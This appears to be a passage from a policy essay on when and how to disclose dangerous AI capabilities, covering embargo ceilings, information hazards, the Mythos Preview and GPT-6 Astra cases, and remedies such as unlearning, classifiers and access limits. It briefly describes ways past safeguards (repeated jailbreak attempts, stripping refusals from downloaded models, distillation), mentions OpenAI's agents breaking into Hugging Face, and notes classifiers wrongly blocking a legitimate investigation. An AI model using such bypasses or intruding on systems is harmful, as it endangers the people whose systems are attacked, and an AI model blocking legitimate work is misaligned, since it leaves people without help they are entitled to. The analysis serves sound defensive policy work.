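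The finder can reduce *c* by privately telling more of the people at risk, but each of them may leak the finding, which shortens *m*. If leaks alone would expose a finding after 14 months on average, and rivals alone after 7, together they would expose it after an average of 4.7 months. Telling 40 large companies may be worth that risk, but telling all the small ones would be close to a public announcement.

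### Four ways to end an embargo

A finder cannot run this calculation every month with reliable numbers, so she needs conditions that other people can check.

A fixed ceiling is the easiest to check. Exodus Intelligence, a security firm, used to withhold the flaws it found from the makers of the affected products. In 2016, after learning that some had gone undetected for four years, it announced that it would disclose each flaw after 90 days. Everyone involved can plan around a date, but someone has to choose it before knowing how long the secret will last. After six months, a finding would have a 22% chance of still being secret if *m* is 4, and a 42% chance if it is 7. In the basic case, silence should end when that chance falls to one in three, so a six-month ceiling would be too long if *m* is 4 and too short if it is 7.

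Silence is meant to give defenders time to prepare, so it could end when they are ready. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would aim to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability became public, but that aim doesn't set an end date. For the water companies, officials could list the systems that must be secure and ask for monthly progress reports. Silence would end if the companies finished early or stopped securing the systems. But the people who report on readiness often benefit from more time. The operator of the Dutch travel card, for example, wasted the time it was given. Readiness is therefore a good reason to end silence early, but defenders not being ready is a poor reason to extend it without limit.

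With reviewed extensions, the finding becomes public unless someone with nothing to gain from secrecy approves another month. This reviewer can use the formula to judge each extension. If *m* is 4, the benefit of another month has to be 2.7 times its harm after four months, 7.4 times after eight and 20 times after a year. Each renewal should therefore require stronger reasons than the last. Officials may instead renew a secret out of habit, as the American government did with some patent secrecy orders.

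The last condition is evidence that others have the capability, which should end silence at once. The group in RAND's study published eight of its own flaws, some because it realised somebody else was about to find them. For an AI capability, the clearest evidence would be an attack that used it, or a freely downloadable model that passed the same tests. A rival company's model with good safeguards is weaker evidence, since attackers may not be able to use the capability, but the reviewer should still expect a shorter lag. But a hostile intelligence service will hide what it has, so the reviewer can't infer much from a lack of evidence about whether the secret has held.

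No single condition is enough, but they can be combined. For a cyber finding in late 2026, a reasonable starting point would be a four-month limit on silence, extendable one month at a time. Silence would end sooner if defenders finished or stopped preparing, or if evidence appeared that others had the capability. Four months is a judgement, based on an average lag of about that length and a guess that private preparation does three times as much good as keeping the public uninformed does harm.

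A biological finding might justify a longer ceiling if only the developer has the model. The public can do little with a warning about a pathogen nobody has made, so *c* may be small, while vaccine work can stay useful for a long time. If *b* were 10 times *c*, the four-month lag would allow about nine months of silence. DNA synthesis companies would need a private warning near the start so they could adjust their screening.

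## Telling the public: a signal to attackers or a basis for accountability

When an embargo ends, the finder still has to choose how much to publish. She can announce that a dangerous capability exists, describe how serious it is, publish her test scores, or explain how she got the model to show it. Opponents of publication think even the bare announcement helps attackers, while supporters think the public needs at least that much to hold developers and governments to account.

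### What an attacker learns from a bare announcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary used to argue for secrecy. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea if a capable reader can work out the details. Even showing that something is possible may lead somebody to copy it.

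Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise even when the information is already public. Attackers have to search among many possible ways to do harm for an effective one, so anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search.

Suppose a government announces that a commercial model can break into the control systems of water companies, without explaining how. A criminal gang that has made its money from fake invoices learns that the model is worth paying for and that water companies are worth attacking. It also learns that somebody has succeeded, so it is less likely to give up after early failures.

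Bostrom concedes that clumsy secrecy can backfire too. An adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, as Flyorov did when the American physicists stopped publishing.

### Defenders who cannot use the warning

An announcement might still be worthwhile if it helped defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that this depends partly on attackers' skill. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone".

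For example, suppose 1,000 gangs want to attack water companies. Ten could discover the model's capability themselves, and 900 wouldn't know how to use it even if told about it. The announcement helps only the other 90. If the finder also releases an easy-to-use tool, some of the 900 could attack too.

Disclosure helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can spread it cheaply. Software usually meets both conditions because it can be patched, but other fields may not. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear knowledge favours attackers even more, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help people shelter from a nuclear attack.

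Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble these cases more often than software does, because many attacks with AI exploit ordinary human habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and no patch can stop people trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

This argument is stronger for a biological finding than for a cyber finding, because a company warned of a cyber threat can at least disconnect old equipment. Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about research, code and trained models, which a reader can use directly. A test score for a model that runs only on its developer's servers helps an attacker much less, because the attacker still needs access to the model and a way past its safeguards.

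They reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, none would hold back, so they ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is a good rule for a laboratory with a new method, but not when attackers already have the capability.

### What the public cannot do without being told

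Suppose a government tester finds in March that a model can break into hospital networks, and the developer releases it in April with weak safeguards. Nobody tells the public. In June thieves use the model to steal a hospital's records. The hospital did not know to hurry its security work. A patient who sues cannot argue that the developer ignored a warning, because her lawyer does not know there was one. Legislators cannot ask the tester's agency why it did nothing, and voters cannot blame the government for that at the next election.

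Keeping the finding secret protects the developer from blame for releasing the model and the government from blame for allowing the release. Because only they know about the finding, the decision to publish it falls to the two parties that publication would embarrass. They may sincerely believe that publication is dangerous, which makes their conflict of interest harder to notice.

Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes an essay on secrecy and national security in which Arthur Kantrowitz argues that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets. Kantrowitz thought openness, at least in peacetime, would serve a country better even if military strength were all that mattered. Bostrom does not go that far, but he thinks outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders demand secrecy.

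Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left accountability out of their calculation. They note that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing, which they think is necessary for holding the laboratories accountable. Even if their result is right about security, it therefore cannot settle whether to publish.

Secret hearings could provide some accountability. A judge can read a sealed report, and a legislative committee can question officials in private. But customers and voters would still not know about the danger, and the officials who control the information might also decide who sees it.

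Meeting many of the current demands for openness would do little harm to security. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wants the White House to publish its testing framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Devin Lynch, a former official in the national cyber director's office, wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for. Neither man asked for information that would teach criminals how to attack a water company. The arguments for secrecy are stronger for attack methods than for the rules of a test.

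### Attacks after software flaws became public

No comparable measurement exists for AI capabilities, but researchers have counted attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were published. One such study is *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006). Arora also worked on the study of patch speed described earlier. The team used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for traffic that matched a known attack on each one during nine periods of 5 to 7 days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was either secret, published without a patch, or patched.

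Arora and colleagues analysed the counts in three ways, and all three suggest that publication brings more attacks.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average change between periods | 0.74 more attacks per machine per day | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | A jump, then a decline | About 31 fewer |

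The effect sizes are unreliable. In the data behind the first row, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the team entered the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting that entry cuts the estimated effect of publishing to about 0.25 and leaves almost no estimated benefit from patching. The last row is also hard to believe, because published flaws attracted fewer than one attack per machine per day on average.

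The first attacks came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw was published with one. Attackers had apparently learned from the patch how the flaw worked.

Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few that were attacked often could strongly influence the results. The team also counted attempts rather than damage, and warned that honeypots attract crude attacks more than sophisticated ones. Honeypots provide no information about attackers who pick a particular organisation, and these may be the attackers most interested in a powerful model.

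A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that finders had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. But according to a Temple University course summary of the study, the total number of attacks did not change, because attacks came earlier and attackers also stopped using the flaw sooner.

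For software, publication seems to have made the harm happen earlier without adding to it. That is less reassuring for a dangerous capability, because without a patch, attacks that start earlier might continue for longer.

The delays have also shortened since these studies. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's Mythos model 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. Its attacks on Windows cost roughly $2,000 each, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

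The software studies therefore support the claim that attackers read what defenders publish, but they provide little evidence of how many extra attacks a capability announcement would cause. Unlike a published flaw, which works against every unpatched machine, a published capability is useful only to someone who can get the model to use it. The extra attacks would also be harder to count. Arora and colleagues could match traffic to a particular flaw, but a capable model may attack through any flaw it finds.

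### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this choice with its own model in the spring of 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher there, had thought in 2019 that OpenAI was unreasonable to suggest that GPT-2, a text generator, might be too dangerous to release. In March 2026 he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*.

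On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), it gave roughly 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* noted that this was the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public.

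#### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but said a great deal about it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and thought the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

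They also outlined the method. They put a program in a sealed container and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model worked on a different file, starting with those most likely to contain bugs, and another copy then checked the reports. A reader with access to a similar model could reproduce most of this in an afternoon.

The team withheld the details of more than 99% of the bugs because nobody had patched them yet. For some of these, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. The team promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker, and admitted that some of its claims would be hard to verify until then.

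#### The charge of marketing

Many security experts thought the announcement was an advertisement. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) pointed out that awe of Anthropic's technology was good for its business, especially if the company was about to go public, as rumoured. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the company's claim to have found "thousands" of severe flaws rested on 198 that people had checked.

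Carlini and colleagues had disclosed that number themselves. Their contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 cases and were within one level in 98%. But the team normally sends the most serious-looking bugs to reviewers first, so those cases may not represent the other bugs.

Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026) collected other objections. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry worm, complained that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old bug that nobody could exploit in OpenBSD, a little-used operating system. This is partly unfair, because the money paid for a thousand runs that also produced several dozen other findings, and an attacker could use the bug to crash machines remotely, though not to take them over. The blog Flying Penguin made the better point that, in the Firefox tests, the model's success rate fell from 72.4% to about 4%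 without two unusually easy flaws, as Anthropic acknowledged in its own report on the model.

A company called AISLE then reproduced one of the published bugs, in the FreeBSD operating system, with eight open-weight models, the smallest of them tiny by current standards. This is quite good evidence for the attention hazard, since a small model may be enough once somebody has said where to look. It is weak support for the sceptics who took it as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special, because AISLE already knew there was a bug to find.

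According to the Financial Express article *Claude Mythos overhyped?*, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had published no independent comparisons and that outsiders could not test the model. The AI critic Gary Marcus also suspected hype but credited the company's restraint. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he repeated a friend's argument that without government oversight nobody can tell justified alarm from advertising.

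UK AISI later supplied some of the missing evidence. Mythos Preview scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its expert-level tasks, so the capability was real, but Anthropic did not remain the only company with it for long. Proving a commercial motive would not have shown that the danger was invented, because a company can also profit from a true warning. The sceptics did show that a developer's own account of severity is weak evidence until someone without a commercial interest has checked it.

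#### What followed

The announcement appears to have changed American policy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House then began rethinking its hands-off approach to AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a history of "scare tactics" but also said the world had to take the threat seriously. CAISI's new testing agreements came in May and President Trump's order in June.

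Supporters of publication can fairly cite this. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that the company was also talking to American officials privately, so the private talks might have had the same effect without the announcement. The new policy did not make the government more open either, since a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

It is much harder to determine whether the announcement caused any attacks. The June account in Hindustan Times describes banks and companies worrying about the model but mentions no attack traced to the announcement. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because a gang that read the news and started using AI would leave no record of why. Comparing attacks before and after 7 April would not settle the question either, because other developers were releasing stronger models in the same months.

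The announcement probably told rival developers little, since Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. The people most likely to have gained were gangs in the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's range, who had access to a capable model but had not thought of using it this way.

### How much to publish

Because these disputes concern different amounts of detail, a finder can weigh each amount separately.

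| What she publishes | What attackers gain | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| The finding exists | A reason to try, and a target if she names one | Grounds to ask what the developer and officials did about it |
| How serious it is | A way to rank it against other methods | A sense of how urgently to prepare or legislate |
| Test results | The likely success rate and cost, and which model to choose | A check on the developer's claims and a comparison with its rivals |
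| The method | A working start | Little directly, though other experts can repeat the test |

A researcher should normally send her method only to the developer and other trusted testers, because publishing it helps attackers most and ordinary readers least. Experts need to repeat her work, but they can do that privately and then say publicly whether they got the same result.

Test results are more useful to attackers than they look. A gang can use a figure such as $2,000 per attack to judge whether the method is worth the money. A public report could include the success rate and test conditions but leave out the cost, which legislators rarely need.

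Once the embargo ends, she could reasonably publish everything except the method and the cost for a cyber finding about a model on its developer's servers. She should publish less about a biological finding, because naming the pathogen that a model helped with shows how severe the finding is but also gives an attacker the idea. She could instead announce that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, and have an independent reviewer confirm that the evidence supports this.

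She can also prepare for accountability while the embargo lasts. If she publishes a hash of her full report on the day she sends it to the developer and the government, she can later prove exactly what she had written by then. Dated acknowledgements from the recipients would prove that they received it. She should add random text to the report before computing the hash, because otherwise somebody could guess a short finding and check the guess against the hash. The hash does not prove that her finding is correct, and labelling the hash would reveal that a finding exists.

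## What counts as a fix when the capability stays in the model

The person who found the router bug could consider the problem fixed once most owners had installed the patch, but someone who finds a dangerous capability may hear only that the developer has "mitigated" it. That could mean a new filter, access for fewer customers, or a year of repairs to other companies' software. The finder needs to know which, because her embargo and the developer's restrictions should last until the danger has fallen.

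One way to rank the remedies is to ask what a thief who had copied the model could still do with it. Filters, monitoring and customer checks run on the developer's servers, so they wouldn't hinder him. Changes to the model itself might slow him down. Repairs to the systems he wants to attack would protect their owners from him and from anyone using a different model. The remedies that would still work after a theft also tend to take the longest.

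### Inside the model

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and UK AISI filtered out text related to biological threats, trained fairly small models on the rest, and then tried to put the knowledge back with further training. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. They did no worse on unrelated subjects, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

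This is encouraging, but a developer who discovers a capability after training would have to train a new model on filtered data, which takes months. Filtering also suits biology better than cyber. Developers can leave out papers about dangerous pathogens, but Carlini and colleagues thought Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so there is no obvious set of documents to leave out.

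Unlearning is a quicker method in which the developer gives a finished model extra training to remove a body of knowledge, then checks that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. But a model that still has the knowledge and has only stopped answering would also pass that check. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be worked out from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so unlearning had not removed most of the knowledge.

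Refusal training isn't meant to remove the capability from the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, an attacker can only reword his request and try again, but if he can download the model, he can remove the refusals.

### Around the model, and who may use it

A classifier that blocks dangerous conversations comes closest to a patch in speed, since a developer can update it for every user at once. But it can also get in the way of people with honest reasons to ask. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

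These errors can hurt the people the safeguards are supposed to protect. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. The staff used open-weight models to help finish it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Monitoring finds misuse that the filters let through, and the developer can then close the account. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A ban takes effect immediately, but it comes after the user has had some help, and they may open another account or switch to an unmonitored model.

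A developer can also restrict access to vetted customers, delay the release or withdraw the model. These steps need no technical breakthrough, but the company must forgo income, and the capability remains intact for approved users, anyone who steals the model and rival developers. Another company can train its own model on a restricted model's answers, and OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that the new model may acquire the skills without the safeguards.

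### Outside the model

The remaining remedies reduce what an attacker could do with the capability. For a cyber finding, software makers repair flaws and owners install the repairs, while for a biological finding, health agencies and drug companies prepare vaccines and treatments. The table compares all the remedies, with rough times, starting with those that would help least against a thief.

| Remedy | Who must act | Time | Test of success | What remains |
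|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Developer | Hours after detection | Whether banned users return | Users nobody has noticed |
| Vetted access, delay or withdrawal | Developer, sometimes a government | Hours to days | How many people can reach the capability | Approved users, theft, rival models |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Developer | Days to weeks | Missed requests and false alarms | The whole capability |
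| Refusal training | Developer | Weeks | Share of disguised requests refused | The whole capability |
| Unlearning | Developer | Weeks | Whether retraining restores the knowledge | Often most of the knowledge |
| Filtered training data | Developer | Months, for a new model | Whether retraining restores the knowledge | Whatever a user puts in the prompt |
| Software repairs | Software makers, then every owner | Weeks per flaw, years for old equipment | Share of systems repaired | Flaws nobody has found |
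| Medical countermeasures | Governments, drug makers, health services | About a year at the very fastest | Clinical trials and doses delivered | Pathogens nobody prepared for |

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested in 2025 making good use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to cheap, widely available ones. She argued that trying to keep a capability out of everyone else's hands indefinitely was the wrong goal. On this view, restricting access is worthwhile mainly because it gives other people time to act. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a similar "defender's window" that is narrowing.

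The buffer suits cybersecurity because defenders can use the dangerous capability themselves to find and fix flaws. One patch can protect everyone who installs it, and it also works against future models.

Vaccine makers can't tell from a model's ability to help design pathogens which one an attacker will choose, and there are too many to prepare for individually. Even for a known virus, a vaccine can arrive too late. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast, and most of the world waited much longer. Open-weight models already trail the leading ones by less than eleven months, so they could have the same capability before a vaccine is ready.

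Some preparations, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and stricter screening by DNA synthesis companies, work against a pathogen nobody has identified. Biological attackers also need materials, laboratory skill and time, so the buffer may last longer than the model lag. I would not count on that extra time, because the same model may be supplying some of the skill.

The cyber buffer helps only organisations that can act on it. Water systems, power suppliers and local governments have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that offers them subsidised access to its models, training and technical help. This should help, but a small water company with no security staff may have nobody to read the model's report.

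### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use a buffer. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got early use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, focusing on sectors such as power, water, health care and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic has also let partners share their findings more widely, including with regulators and maintainers of open-source software.

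Anthropic announced in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The announcement gave no total for the flaws partners had repaired.

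There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Its models propose candidate flaws, and outside security firms check some of them before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic sends most of its reports without that check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them that way. Anthropic's own counts give this picture:

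| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. Over those months, maintainers released about three patches and received about 21 reports a day. At that patching rate, they would need nearly four years to clear November's backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

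That projection is probably too pessimistic, since some reports are wrong and need no patch, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. In May the company could also fairly say that most reports were still within the usual 90 days, but by November this no longer explained the older ones. Its other explanation, that maintainers are overloaded, holds up better. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

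By November, outside firms had checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 checked findings, partly for lack of capacity, along with 3,225 unchecked ones. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither checked nor reported. Anthropic (2026) notes on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed, so the 629 isn't a count of protected systems.

#### What the critics found

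Patrick Garrity has tracked the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contains his harshest count. He could find only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic's total is 629, and its published definitions don't explain the difference. Garrity also found 442 flaws in the standard public catalogue that he could credit to Anthropic, so the ledger does seem to understate the work.

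He also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That is hard to judge from his data, because a flaw fixed before attackers noticed it would look the same as one they would never have used.

His complaint about quality is stronger. Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28%. Yet the company reported that 94.2% of checked findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers decline to fix. The rate is therefore a fair measure of whether the model reports nonexistent bugs, but a poor one of how many useful reports a maintainer gets.

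Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, which many programs use to transfer data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, assessed 25 of the first 34, and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were minor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the change that led to cases like his. In October Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. The company was short of people to check findings, and the scanner moves some of that work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

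In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic piece of public relations and thought the small number of patches was fishy. He objected most to having to trust Anthropic about details it would not release. But a responsible finder withholds the details of an unpatched flaw, and the ledger's hashes will let outsiders check them later.

Glasswing found real flaws, and large companies such as Mozilla fixed theirs quickly. For volunteer projects, it mostly showed that the buffer runs out before people can make full use of it. Nearly seven months after the announcement, about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch.

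### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relied mainly on safeguards and access limits when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It tightened security by using isolated test environments, restricting network access and strengthening protection for the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

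OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked requests to write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue has looser safeguards for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models to approved organisations that test defences by attacking them.

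The best published evidence for the safeguards is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and refusal is only the first barrier, since OpenAI also runs classifiers and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. A refusal rate is therefore of limited use without a measure of how many attempts an attacker gets before OpenAI notices.

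#### Access that can widen again

The limits also applied to approved users. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a later OpenAI test of attacks on remote systems, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access. In the same test, GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI launched on 5 November for selected Daybreak Red customers, completed 95% of the tasks. OpenAI rates that model Critical as well. Two months after restricting Astra, OpenAI was therefore selling a stronger version of the restricted capability to those customers.

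This may well be the right decision, because the new model's users are finding and repairing flaws. But the developer makes it alone, and a fix that relies on controlling access lasts only as long as the developer chooses to keep it. The developer also has a commercial interest in the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue.

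Vetting also becomes weaker as the list grows. By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak access, according to SecurityBrief Asia. If each had, for illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 86%. OpenAI could still spot the intruder's requests, so monitoring matters more for a long list than a short one.

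Monitoring has its own risks. In October OpenAI told individual Daybreak Blue users that it would train its models on their sessions from 29 November, partly to strengthen its safeguards against misuse. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) points out that those sessions can contain unpatched flaws in other companies' products. A researcher who had promised a vendor secrecy could have broken the embargo just by using the tool. OpenAI promised an opt-out after users complained.

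Some researchers also say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). These researchers have an interest in wider access, but the Hugging Face investigation shows that the problem exists. A restriction that stops more defenders than attackers makes the reported danger worse.

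### When to call a finding remediated

People use "fixed" and "mitigated" for very different outcomes, so two words with separate tests would help. A finding is contained if attackers can't readily use the model. It is remediated if they would gain little even with the model in their hands. For a cyber finding, I would propose four conditions:

1. **Safeguards hold.** An outside tester repeats the original test on the version customers can use, with a fixed budget for getting past the safeguards, and succeeds less often than a limit set beforehand.
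2. **Access is known.** The developer can name everyone who has the unrestricted version, and an auditor has checked the list and the protection of the parameters.
3. **Repairs are installed.** The owners of an agreed share of the exposed systems, say 95% of a list drawn up at the start, have installed the repairs or disconnected the equipment.
4. **A new search finds little.** A newer model searches the repaired systems and finds less than a tenth as many serious flaws as the first search did.

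A finding that meets the first two conditions is contained, and one that meets the last two is remediated. The percentages are judgements, and officials should set them before the work starts so that nobody can adjust them to match the result.

| Condition | Mythos Preview and Glasswing | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | Anthropic kept the model from the public, so this was not needed at first | 91.5% refusal in OpenAI's own test; UK AISI's December test ran with cyber safeguards off |
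| Access is known | About 200 organisations | A few testers, then a growing list of approved customers |
| Repairs are installed | 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws patched; installation not measured | OpenAI's later model has produced patches for Linux and Firefox, with some still in progress |
| A new search finds little | Firefox probably fails | Too early to test |

Firefox is the closest thing to a test of the fourth condition. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview's help by May, and in November GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. The comparison is rough, because programmers had changed the browser in the meantime and Anthropic did not say how serious the 271 were. Still, 81 is a lot of serious flaws to find after months of repairs with one of the best tools available. The later model was stronger, and attackers will usually also have a stronger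 model than the one used for repairs.

Anthropic contained Mythos Preview in the spring, provided its list of users was sound, but it did not remediate the finding. It has since released related models to the public, so containment now depends on their safeguards. OpenAI's evidence indicates that Astra is contained, but an outside tester should repeat the jailbreak tests before anyone relies on that conclusion.

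Biology would need different versions of the last two conditions. Officials could send disguised test orders to DNA synthesis companies to see how many get through, and they could count doses of a vaccine for the pathogens the model helped with. But they could not list every pathogen the model might help with later, so a biological finding would probably stay contained for years without being remediated. A declaration of containment should therefore expire, perhaps after three months, unless someone repeats the tests. It should lapse at once if a model that anyone can download shows the same capability on the original test.

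## Government power to withdraw a model: recall law and the Fable 5 order of June 2026

Developers usually contain a dangerous model voluntarily, but a government that thinks a developer has done too little may want to order the model off the market. Recall laws have long given governments that power over cars, toys and household appliances. No general American law gives the government the same power over AI models, so the Trump administration used export controls when it wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026.

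### How a recall works

Two American laws set out the usual steps for a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the 1966 law on vehicles, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the 1972 law on most household goods.

The company has to report first. A carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its cars have a safety defect. A company that makes or sells consumer goods must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If it isn't sure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Peloton agreed in 2023 to pay about $19 million, partly because the CPSC charged it with waiting too long to report that one of its treadmills was pulling in children.

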